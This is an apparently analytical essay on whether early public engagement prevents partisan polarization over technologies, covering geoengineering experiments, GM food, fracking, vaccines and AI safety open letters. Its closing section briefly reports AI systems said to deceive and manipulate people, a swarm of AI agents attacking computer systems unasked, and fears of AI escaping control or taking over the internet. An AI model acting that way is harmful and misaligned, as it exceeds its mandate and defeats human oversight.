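The Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering covered two different kinds of proposal. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air, for example by planting forests or filtering the air with machines. It is slow, but it deals with the cause of warming. Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation management, leaves the gas in the air and reduces the sunlight that reaches the ground. The proposals include white roofs, brighter clouds over the sea, mirrors in space and reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather.

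The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo showed that particles in the stratosphere can cool the Earth. It lowered temperatures by about 0.5°C for about two years, according to *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013). The Royal Society rated stratospheric particles the fastest, cheapest and most effective form of geoengineering, but potentially more dangerous than carbon removal. They might damage the ozone layer or change rainfall. If a country started releasing particles and then stopped, temperatures would also rise rapidly, because the carbon dioxide would still be there. ORBIT (2020), a British body that promotes responsible research, notes that this creates an early need for international rules. It adds that the Royal Society and the US Government Accountability Office both recommended public engagement.

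Many critics also fear moral hazard, meaning that people may make less effort to cut emissions if they think a cheap remedy is coming.

### The first public dialogues

In 2010 the Natural Environment Research Council, which funds British environmental science, commissioned a public dialogue on geoengineering. Groups of citizens in Birmingham, Cardiff and St Austell discussed the main proposals with scientists. They generally preferred carbon removal to reflecting sunlight, and liked methods that seemed natural, such as planting forests. Ipsos' *Experiment Earth* (2010), the final report, made recommendations to research funders that September. Although the dialogue was early, it came too late to influence the research councils' decision in March to fund SPICE, the project that would soon propose Britain's first outdoor test.

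*Crafting a public for geoengineering* describes a second research programme, which included workshops with ordinary citizens from the start. It also describes focus groups on solar geoengineering held in Durham, Newcastle and London in December 2011. *A Sociotechnical Framework for Governing Climate Engineering* lists five conditions for public acceptance that emerged from focus groups. People would need confidence that climate science is a reliable guide to policy, that research can foresee the side effects, that it can show the method works, that governance will be effective, and that democracy can cope with the technology. Few technologies could meet all five, so accepting geoengineering only on these conditions comes close to rejecting it.

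### The SPICE balloon

SPICE stands for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol led the project, with partners at Cambridge, Oxford and the Hadley Centre. The idea, as Parkhill and Pidgeon explain in a report on the project's public workshops, was to pump particles up a 20-kilometre pipe held aloft by a balloon. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also wanted to try a small version outdoors, spraying water from a hose hung from a tethered balloon a little over half a mile up. Discover's *Climate Engineers Get a PR Lesson* puts the cost at $200,000. The test was meant to show how the balloon and hose behaved and could not have affected the climate.

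The research councils required an outside panel to review the plans at a "stage gate" before the team could go ahead with the test. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety but wanted the team to do more to find out what other people thought and to consider how others might use the technology. At the councils' request, SPICE developed a programme of public dialogue and interviews with interested groups.

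*Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project* found that almost all of the ordinary citizens who took part were willing to let the balloon test proceed, but very few were comfortable with using particles to cool the planet. They also wanted international governance of any further research.

Campaign groups were less willing to separate the test from its purpose. After the team announced its plans in the summer of 2011, more than 50 organisations signed a letter of protest. The test was due in October, but the councils postponed it to allow more time for engagement.

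The SPICE researchers then interviewed 29 people: 12 from environmental and humanitarian organisations, 11 scientists and six others. They also ran a workshop for 15 people from similar backgrounds. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo stress that they chose these people for their critical but constructive views and that the group did not represent the public. Nearly everyone agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk, but also that it was contentious and needed more discussion. "The purpose was the problem," one of them said. Many feared that each harmless experiment would make the next easier to justify, until somebody deployed the technology.

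A patent application for the balloon technology, filed before the project began, named two SPICE researchers as inventors, although they did not own the rights. Some critics saw this as confirmation that the test was a step towards a product. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and the uncertainty over intellectual property. The laboratory and computer work continued.

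Stilgoe and colleagues consider the process uncomfortable but worthwhile. Their view calls for some caution because they were judging their own project, though scientists who had just lost an experiment had little obvious reason to praise the process that stopped it.

They also object to a popular proposal for avoiding such disputes. Edward Parson and David Keith had suggested banning experiments above a certain environmental effect and letting very small ones go ahead freely. SPICE would have passed easily. Stilgoe and colleagues reply that such a threshold won't satisfy people who object to an experiment's purpose. That fairly describes what happened to SPICE, but purposes are difficult to regulate because researchers can simply describe theirs differently. At about the same time, an American project called E-PEACE ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation. It was clearly relevant to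 geoengineering but did not use the label, and attracted much less attention.

### SCoPEx and the cost of consulting late

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was more ambitious. Its scientists wanted to eventually release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for the summer of 2021 in northern Sweden, would have tested only the equipment.

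UC Davis School of Law's *Even Research Into Tinkering With the Sky to Fight Climate Change Needs Public Support* explains that Harvard had set up an independent committee early on to advise on the science, the risks and the need to consult people outside the project. Swedish environmentalists, scientists and indigenous groups still opposed the planned balloon flight, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, complained that the project had arranged the flight without talking to them. The committee then advised Harvard to consult people in Sweden before trying again. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

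SCoPEx had early advice on engagement from an American committee, but this was no substitute for talking with people in Sweden, where the balloon was to fly. The project engaged them late or not at all, so its failure is weak evidence against upstream engagement.

Withholding plans from the public does not always prevent opposition either. In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. They had kept the plan quiet to avoid protests, and city officials learned of it from the press. Consultants found no significant health risk, but in June the city council voted unanimously to stop the experiment.

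### Does geoengineering news calm the climate debate?

Some researchers hoped that geoengineering might ease the older dispute over climate science. If cultural cognition explains why free-market supporters doubt that science, they should be more open to it when it is presented with a technological remedy.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. One group read a news story that called for tighter limits on carbon dioxide, a second read about scientists who wanted research on geoengineering to supplement such limits, and a third read about an unrelated subject. Everyone then assessed the same climate study, a composite of two published papers.

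People with opposed cultural outlooks disagreed less about the study's validity if they had first read about geoengineering. The effect was partial, and *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, an earlier version of the paper, says that news about geoengineering "helps to offset" the division. The experiment also showed no sign of moral hazard, in which the prospect of geoengineering makes people complacent about climate change. In the World Economic Forum's *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change?* (2015), Kahan says the team found "exactly the opposite" of complacency. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, noted that opponents of SPICE had used the moral hazard argument to get the test postponed.

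The geologist Andy Skuce (2015) argues in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* that the text about geoengineering that participants read did not reflect mainstream scientific opinion. His criticism doesn't refute the psychological finding, since people did respond to what they read. But an honest communicator can't use the effect if it depends on a misleading text.

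The result on moral hazard has held up better. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (2025) tested a text that gave both sides and found no average drop in support. Olaf Corry, a political scientist, replied that public opinion may not decide whether governments cut emissions. Ministers or oil companies could feel less pressure to cut emissions even if voters still support cuts, and no survey experiment on the public can rule that out.

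Kahan's experiment measured how divided people were over climate science after a short reading. At the time, geoengineering was not associated with any political party. Since then, many American conservatives have come to distrust geoengineering itself.

### Chemtrails and the state bans

Aircraft leave white trails when water vapour in their exhaust freezes. Since the 1990s some people have believed that the trails, which they call "chemtrails", contain chemicals a government is secretly spraying. Solar geoengineering would involve aircraft spraying chemicals, so the real proposal and the conspiracy theory are easy to confuse.

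Surveys suggest that belief in a secret programme of harmful spraying grew and then levelled off. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) collects the earlier figures. In 2010, about 17% of people in the United States, Canada and Britain thought such a programme was completely or partly real. In 2016, between 28% and 38% of Americans did, depending on the measure. In the paper's own survey of 3,076 Americans in September 2024, 20% did and another 39% were unsure. The surveys differ too much to establish a decline, but they don't suggest that belief has kept rising.

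Belief in the theory does seem to have become more partisan. The 2016 researchers found no apparent difference by party, whereas in 2024 conservatives were clearly more likely to believe in the spraying. Still, when Buck and colleagues asked respondents for the first thing that solar geoengineering brought to mind, only 1.3% mentioned chemtrails or something similar, while 25% rejected the technology in strong terms.

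Legislators have taken up the theory anyway. Tennessee passed the first state ban in 2024. The law treats it as "documented" that the federal government may disperse chemicals in geoengineering experiments, according to a passage quoted in Serrano's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law*. Florida followed in 2025. Its law requires the state to investigate residents' complaints about suspected weather modification, and public airports must report monthly on aircraft equipped for it or lose state funding. The sponsor, a Republican state senator, wanted to "separate fact from fiction", according to Florida Politics' *Gov. DeSantis signs controversial chemtrails legislation*.

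Louisiana also has a ban, which it amended in 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026) forbids releasing substances to alter the weather or sunlight by any means, "including by the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine". A bill introduced in the Wyoming Legislature, *HB0012* (2026), listed "smart dust" and genetically modified particles among the contaminants.

SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) finds proposals in 37 states and the federal government since 2023, but it includes bills that would only require people to disclose what they are doing. Most bills fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) found that legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the latest session and passed one. The federation opposes the bans and points out that nobody in Florida was doing what the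 state has outlawed.

### What the surveys show

Buck and colleagues also asked respondents, who had first read a short description that mentioned several risks, whether they supported further research on solar geoengineering.

| Further research | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 50% | 28% | 19% | 33% |
| Neither | 24% | 24% | 19% | 24% |
| Oppose | 26% | 48% | 61% | 44% |

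The partisan gap in support is 31 points, about as wide as the gap on fracking in 2013, and most Republicans are opposed. About a third of the respondents came from five areas that the researchers oversampled, including Alaska and West Virginia, so the national percentages are approximate. The oversampling is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

*Not Yet Partisan* (Koski and Manson, 2026), however, analyses a survey of 3,210 American adults from two years earlier, in 2022, and finds that party strongly predicted views on carbon taxes but was a weak and inconsistent guide to opinion on solar geoengineering. Values mattered more. Egalitarians were more supportive of research, and individualists were more likely to want the technology never used. This does not fit easily with the expectation that free-market conservatives would welcome it as an alternative to regulation.

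The gap may have opened between 2022 and 2024, as conservative politicians and commentators began to talk about weather control. This is hard to confirm because the surveys asked different questions about different texts, and nobody interviewed the same people twice. In 2025, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues still described solar geoengineering as little known and not yet widely framed in partisan terms (*Political ideology and views toward solar geoengineering in the United States*).

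Opinion certainly varies with survey wording. Support for research was 72% in the 2010 survey, 81% in one published in 2019 and 50% among Americans in one from 2023. Buck and colleagues warn against reading their own 33% as the latest point in a long decline, because their survey text listed more risks than some earlier surveys did. More than half of their respondents had never heard of solar geoengineering before the survey.

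A telephone survey of 700 Americans in late 2025 suggests that people hold these opinions loosely. Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment* (2025) reports that 69% agreed that adding materials to the atmosphere to reduce warming would do more harm than good. Yet 53% agreed that if humans are warming the planet, they will be able to cool it through "atmospheric engineering methods", so many respondents must have agreed with both statements.

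A survey of 30 countries by Chad Baum and colleagues, published in 2024, found that people in the poorer countries of the global South were more favourable to climate intervention than people in richer countries. Buck and colleagues cite focus groups, held in 22 countries, in which participants widely wanted a say in research, though some doubted that public engagement would be worth much in a polarized and sensational media environment.

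### Politicians, governments and investors in 2026

American party leaders have not yet taken fixed sides. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary in the Trump administration, supports state bans on geoengineering research. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former California official who sees interest in the technology mainly among politicians on the left. But *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports a former Trump adviser's argument that geoengineering research could give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. If that argument caught on, the parties could swap sides. In Germany, the far-right AfD, which rejects the science of man-made warming, has repeatedly raised concerns about the technology.

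Scientists disagree among themselves. Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls for an end to public funding for research, while others now want to move faster. More than 250 people met behind closed doors in Reykjavik in October 2026 and remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

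Governments and private sources are both providing money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for 21 projects in May 2025, including several outdoor experiments, and promised to consult local people before each experiment. Philanthropists had announced more than $100 million by 2024. The start-up Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 to develop a system that it hopes governments will pay for. Another company, Make Sunsets, released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking anyone, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies increasingly seeking a strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

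### Failure, or a public that said no?

SPICE was a failure for anyone who wanted engagement to win acceptance, but advocates of upstream engagement who want better decisions can point to some achievements. The process revealed the patent and the lack of rules, and the research councils delayed the test while the team consulted more people. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* argues that the controversy was also productive for science, because people stopped taking the technology's cost and feasibility for granted.

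The evidence suggests that the public did not stop the project. Nearly all the citizens in the workshops would have let the balloon fly. The scientists and their funders gave way after campaign groups objected. The campaigners may have been right about where the research would lead, and the citizens shared their unease about that. But an organisation that consults both groups has to decide whose view counts, and SPICE had no rule for doing so.

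Engagement also gave careful researchers a reason to stop but did not restrain anyone else. SPICE's team cancelled its water-hose experiment partly because there were no rules for outdoor tests. Over a decade later, private companies could raise money for the same technology with far less public scrutiny than that experiment received. This is mainly a failure of governments, since public dialogue cannot create international law, but it weakens the claim that early discussion keeps a technology under control.

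A few workshops in British cities were unlikely to reach legislators in Tennessee or affect the partisan gap in the United States. The chemtrails theory predates those workshops, though publicity about SPICE and SCoPEx may have given believers new material. By 2016, conspiracy theories made up about 60% of social media discussion of geoengineering, according to research that Buck and colleagues cite, but nobody has shown that engagement caused this. The United States never held a national dialogue on geoengineering, and about half of Americans in the 2024 survey were unsure whether their government was already spraying chemicals to cool the planet.

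## Whether timing predicted polarization in the four cases

Americans split by party over fracking but not over GM food, although officials consulted the public late on both. A country can therefore avoid a party split without early engagement. The four cases are not enough to show that early engagement prevents a split, because only nanotechnology had much of it in the United States.

The table starts from the first organised exchange with the public, even if it changed nothing. The partisan gaps are American.

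| | GM food | Nanotechnology | Fracking | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage at first engagement | Britain: before most products arrived (1994). US: mass use (1999) | First products on sale, main funding decisions still ahead (2003–05) | US: mass use (2010). Britain: first trials (2013) | Britain: before any outdoor test (2010). US: no national dialogue |
| Kind of engagement | Britain: citizens' panel, later open meetings. US: official meetings | Workshops, citizens' jury | US: official meetings, later workshops. Britain: focus groups, workshops | Workshops, focus groups |
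| Public awareness at the time | Britain: high by 2003. US: many unaware they ate it | Very low | US: low | Very low |
| Visible effects on daily life | Unlabelled ingredients in ordinary food | Few | Wells, lorries, royalties, small earthquakes | None |
| Fit with American party disputes | Weak | Weak | Strong (energy) | Partial (climate) |
| Controversy | Fierce in Europe, milder in the US | Little | Fierce in both countries | Fierce among campaigners; three US state bans |
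| Partisan gap | 1 point (2016) | None found (2006) | 45 points (2024) | Weak (2022), 31 points (2024) |

### Entries open to dispute

Britain's engagement on GM food counts as early only because the entry starts with the 1994 London consensus conference, and it would count as late if the entry started with GM Nation? in 2003.

The entry for nanotechnology's partisan gap is based on Kahan's 2006 survey. A gap could have opened later without anyone measuring it, though party leaders never fought over the subject.

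The entry for American fracking includes the EPA's 2010 meetings, which involved barely any two-way exchange. Without them, the start date would be even later, with the California workshops of 2014.

The entries for geoengineering are the least certain. It fits party disputes only partly, because a conservative might welcome a technical alternative to regulation or might see no problem to fix. The evidence on its partisan gap comes from two surveys that disagree, and the early workshops were British.

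### What each view gets right and wrong

The view that early engagement prevents polarization fits nanotechnology, which had early engagement and no partisan split, and fracking, which had late engagement and a wide split. It also fits geoengineering if only American engagement counts. It does not fit GM food in the United States, where engagement came late and the parties still agree. Early engagement also did not prevent controversy over geoengineering, since protests followed Britain's early workshops.

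The view that public engagement has little effect can explain why a few workshops left national opinion unchanged. The claim that engagement causes division has less support. Nanotechnology had many engagement exercises and little conflict, and the American parties were already about 30 points apart on fracking two years before the Californian workshops. The geoengineering project SPICE fits the claim better, because protests followed the announcement of its balloon test. But the cloud-brightening experiment in Alameda was halted even though it had been kept secret.

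The partisan gaps best fit the view that party and values matter most. Fracking fitted an existing dispute over energy and split the parties, while GM food and nanotechnology fitted no existing dispute and did not split them. However, leaders' cues cannot explain the early gap on fracking, because it existed while a Democratic president was praising natural gas. Values also do not easily explain views on geoengineering, since individualists were more likely to want it never used.

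It is also much easier to judge how well a technology fits party disputes once the outcome is known. In 1998 an observer might reasonably have expected GM food to divide Americans, because it set environmental groups against a large corporation and raised questions about regulation. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to rate technologies for fit before any polling by party.

### Three ways to measure "early"

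Which cases count as early depends on how timing is measured. Because the outcome is American opinion, this comparison uses only engagement in the United States, which excludes geoengineering.

| "Early" measured against | GM food (1999) | Nanotechnology (from 2003) | Fracking (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert debate | Late: 24 years after Asilomar | Early | Late: six years after the EPA's first study |
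| Sales | Late | Late for the first products | Late |
| Public awareness | Early for many people | Early | Early for many people |
| Party split | No | No | Yes |

Every measure of timing puts GM food and fracking in the same category, yet only fracking divided the political parties. Relative to expert debate, engagement came early only for nanotechnology, which fits the view that early engagement prevents polarization. Timing relative to sales or public awareness can't explain why the outcomes differ, because no case was clearly early by the first measure and all were early by the second.

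The parties were already divided over fracking when pollsters first asked about it, so nobody can judge the timing of engagement by when the parties took sides, as advocates might prefer.

### Why four cases prove little

The four technologies are well known partly because people fought over them or expected to. Many others, including Kahan's examples of X-rays and artificial sweeteners, never divided Americans by party. A random sample of technologies would probably include many with no public dialogue and no party split, which would make engagement look less necessary.

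Fracking and geoengineering are also both part of the wider American argument over climate and energy, so they are not independent cases, and the table may count one party dispute twice. With so few cases and so many possible causes, several explanations fit equally well.

Reverse causation is another problem, because both GM Nation? and the British dialogues on nanotechnology were responses to conflict or the fear of it. Engagement can therefore look harmful even when it helps, just as seeing a doctor can look harmful because people who see one are sicker on average than people who do not.

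There is also no comparison case, such as a similar country that developed nanotechnology without any public engagement. None of the four technologies provides the most informative case, which would be early engagement in a country whose party leaders then took opposite sides.

### Two vaccines introduced by different routes

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two American vaccines. The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted infection that is the main cause of cervical cancer. The hepatitis B vaccine protects against a virus that spreads through sex and blood and can cause liver cancer. Federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children and the HPV vaccine for all girls, and left states to decide whether to require them for school. According to NEJM Journal Watch, eight years after each recommendation, 36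 states and the District of Columbia required the hepatitis B vaccine, while only one state and the District required the HPV vaccine.

*A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) traces the difference to decisions by Merck, the maker of the HPV vaccine Gardasil. Merck asked the FDA for fast-track approval, which is reserved for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, so the vaccine that reached the market in 2006 was for girls and women only, and journalists asked in headlines whether it would encourage promiscuity. Merck then paid for a campaign to have state legislatures require the vaccine for school. The campaign worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.

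Merck also gave money to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered vaccination for schoolgirls, but the Republican-controlled legislature overturned the order before it took effect. Support from a trusted conservative was not enough to persuade other conservatives, which suggests that their values mattered more.

The hepatitis B vaccine mostly reached school lists through state health boards, which attract little political attention. Parents usually heard about it from a paediatrician they had chosen and trusted. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that hepatitis B coverage stayed at about 90% while legislators argued over the HPV vaccine. By 2013 only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series.

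Kahan and colleagues had tested part of this explanation with fictional experts, as they did for nanotechnology. Participants divided most over the HPV vaccine when each side's case came from an expert who seemed to share that side's values. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared. This shows that signals of group conflict can divide people over the vaccine, but not that Merck's campaign sent those signals. Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as vaccination stayed voluntary, which is better evidence of the campaign's role.

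The comparison between the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines does not support early public debate. Argument over the HPV vaccine began before its approval, while most states already required the hepatitis B vaccine by the time organised opposition grew. A lobbying campaign is not public engagement, but the route Kahan and Landrum prefer, through boards insulated from politics, is nearly the opposite of upstream engagement and may reduce conflict by giving the public less say.

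### Challenges to Kahan's account

The two vaccines were less alike than the account suggests. Kahan and Landrum date the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s, but the FDA first approved one in 1981. Doctors had used hepatitis B vaccines for a decade, mainly in adults at high risk, before officials recommended vaccinating all infants in 1991. By then magazines were warning that people could catch the virus from ear piercing or at a nail salon, and many readers associated it with AIDS. From 1993 a federal programme paid for vaccines for uninsured children. Any of these factors could have made school requirements for the hepatitis B vaccine easier to accept, whichever body imposed them.

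The requirements did not always come through administrative agencies either. Eagle Forum (1999), a conservative group's newsletter opposing the requirements, complained that lobbyists had pushed Ohio's through the legislature without notice or debate. Its medical claims are unreliable, but it cites a newspaper for this account. If the account is right, a legislature could require the vaccine without a national controversy, and publicity may have mattered more than which body decided.

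Officials also played down sex. The newsletter quotes a hepatitis B coordinator who told the *New York Times* in 1997 that they did not want "to have to battle people's moral philosophy". Playing down sex would have been harder with a vaccine sold only for girls. Kahan's statement that there was no political controversy is slightly too strong, because the House Committee on Government Reform held a hearing on the vaccine in May 1999 (*Hepatitis B Vaccine*, 1999), though the opposition came too late to stop most states.

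It is also uncertain whether Merck's campaign caused the later pattern in vaccination. Wang (2016) reports a study in which adolescent vaccination rates followed state voting patterns. A researcher on the study suggested checking infant vaccination rates too. If those showed the same pattern, the cause would have to be broader than one company's campaign for one vaccine.

The HPV controversy did not permanently determine parents' behaviour either. About 63% of adolescents have now completed the vaccine series, even though very few states require it. Virginia's requirement, the first to pass, has such generous exemptions that *The feminization of HPV* calls it impossible to enforce.

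### The hepatitis B vaccine's calm did not last

In slides for a talk, Scheufele (2025) argued that language matters early on because an established way of describing an issue is "virtually impossible to change". Hepatitis B is a counterexample. The press first presented it as a disease of drug users, gay men and health workers, then as a threat to everybody. Vaccine critics later revived the older description to argue that babies did not need the shot.

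Support for the hepatitis B vaccine now differs by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025) reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said they would probably recommend it for a newborn in their household. A January poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked whether several vaccines were safe for children.

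| Vaccine | Democrats confident it is safe | Republicans confident it is safe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| COVID-19 | 79% | 28% | 51 points |

Most people in both parties still trust the hepatitis B vaccine, so the debate over it has not yet hardened. Behaviour differs less between the parties than opinion does. In KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine*, 13% of Republican parents and 3% of Democratic parents said they had skipped or delayed it.

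Recent cues from leaders probably contributed to the gap. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, replaced the members of the federal vaccine committee, and in December 2025 the new members voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby. Legal challenges have put that decision on hold. But the share of newborns vaccinated began to fall around 2023, before Kennedy took office, and went from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026 (Chatlani 2026, *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply*). The fight over COVID-19 vaccines may have started the decline, but these figures can't establish that.

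Politics has not affected every childhood vaccine in the same way. In KFF's January poll, at least 80% of each party trusted the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In October, KFF (2026) again found high confidence across parties in many long-standing childhood vaccines. The hepatitis B vaccine's quiet introduction may have delayed division over it by decades, but did not prevent that division once national politicians took up the subject.

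### Gene editing and synthetic biology

Synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, offers only a weak further check. Scheufele's slides compare how much people think nuclear power, nanotechnology and synthetic biology conflict with moral or religious views. The comparison does not separate Republicans from Democrats, so it cannot show whether opinion follows party.

There is better evidence on local controversy. Oxitec met immediate opposition when it proposed releasing genetically engineered sterile male mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) attributes this to a failure to discuss with residents, at the start, whether there was a problem that justified a new technology. That is plausible, and it explains why reassurance about safety might not have been enough. But a case picked because opposition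 broke out cannot show how often earlier engagement would have prevented it. The same applies to gene drives, which use gene editing to spread a trait through a wild population. Stirling and his co-authors want communities to compare gene drives with other solutions before any release, which could improve the decision even if residents still disagreed.

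## When AI experts took their concerns to the public

Many of the experts who have warned about AI also work on it, just as the biologists at the Asilomar conference worked on recombinant DNA. But the biologists held their debate about twenty years before anyone sold GM food, and the best-known warnings about AI came after its products had reached a mass market. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first of the big open letters followed four months later.

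### Why the field kept quiet

Most of the people behind these warnings belong to the field of AI safety, which studies how to keep powerful AI systems under human control. Its most serious concern is existential risk, the chance that such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, the field deliberately excluded the public for years, and its members preferred to talk to each other, company executives and officials they could reach directly.

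Experts worried about AI discussed their concerns openly, but few of them tried to win over the wider public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and in January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, invited AI researchers to Asilomar itself to agree on principles.

*Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 blog post, summarizes the responses to a question about whether AI safety work should include public outreach. Most people in the field thought only research was useful at that stage, and that even outreach to elites should wait. They reasoned that nobody knew how to make a highly advanced system safe, so there was no policy to ask for. They also thought regulation might restrict careful developers and leave the field to careless ones. One answer compared working on AI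 safety in 2017 to working on climate change in 1900.

The blogger was not convinced, because governments could at least help the main developers coordinate, and polarization seemed to be a danger of confrontational campaigning rather than careful, friendly outreach. That may be right, but even friendly campaigners can't control how reporters and politicians present their message.

Experts who have no policy to propose have good reason not to lobby for one, but less reason to avoid asking the public who should own the technology or be held responsible when it fails.

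People in the field also feared that attention would start a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. This fear had some basis. Bostrom's book, a warning about superintelligence, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, as Transformer points out, and OpenAI is now among the companies closest to building it. But the book did so by influencing a few wealthy founders, so the episode is little evidence of how a conversation with ordinary citizens would have turned out.

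Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, credits the "inside game" of quiet contact with officials for parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. The order and the institute both came after the first open letters, so publicity may deserve some of the credit too.

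### From the pause letter to calls for a slowdown

| Date | Warning | What it asked for | Where the technology stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Work on controlling AI before anyone builds superintelligence | Narrow AI in search engines and phones; no general chatbots in wide use |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's open letter | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | ChatGPT four months old, with an estimated 100 million users by January |
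| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Making the risk a global priority | Technology companies adding chatbots to their products |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | ChatGPT at about 800 million users a week |
| July 2026 | Letter from AI company employees | American support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI | Companies say they may be close to automating AI research |
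| September 2026 | Essay by the head of Anthropic, which rivals endorsed | Slower improvement of the most capable models | AI already speeding up its own development |

The March 2023 letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It gathered over 30,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. In 1974 Paul Berg and his colleagues had asked a small community of biologists to stop certain experiments, and they complied. The AI companies, however, were competing for customers, and each had reason to fear that the others would keep training if it paused.

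The letter also angered researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit. They said it gave too much attention to speculative risks. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe how this came to look like a war between two camps, "ethics" and "safety". They think this is mostly a caricature, since people in both camps want strong regulation and doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously. One real difference is that the safety camp thinks AI may eventually escape human control, while the ethics camp considers this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The quarrel did not follow party lines, but Bristow and colleagues feared that sorting experts into opposed groups would help to politicize the subject.

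In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no policy, which probably made it easier for people who opposed a pause to sign.

The October 2025 statement went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its supporters argued that existing systems already deceive and manipulate people in ways researchers cannot fully control, according to Improve the News' *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban*. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gave the public a veto on paper, but the short statement did not explain how to determine whether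 the public had agreed.

The next appeal came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the technical or political tools to slow everyone together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter was more cautious than the 2023 one because it asked for the ability to slow down without calling for a slowdown.

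Six weeks later, some of the same people asked for the slowdown itself. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in early September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, had all endorsed its direction.

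In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

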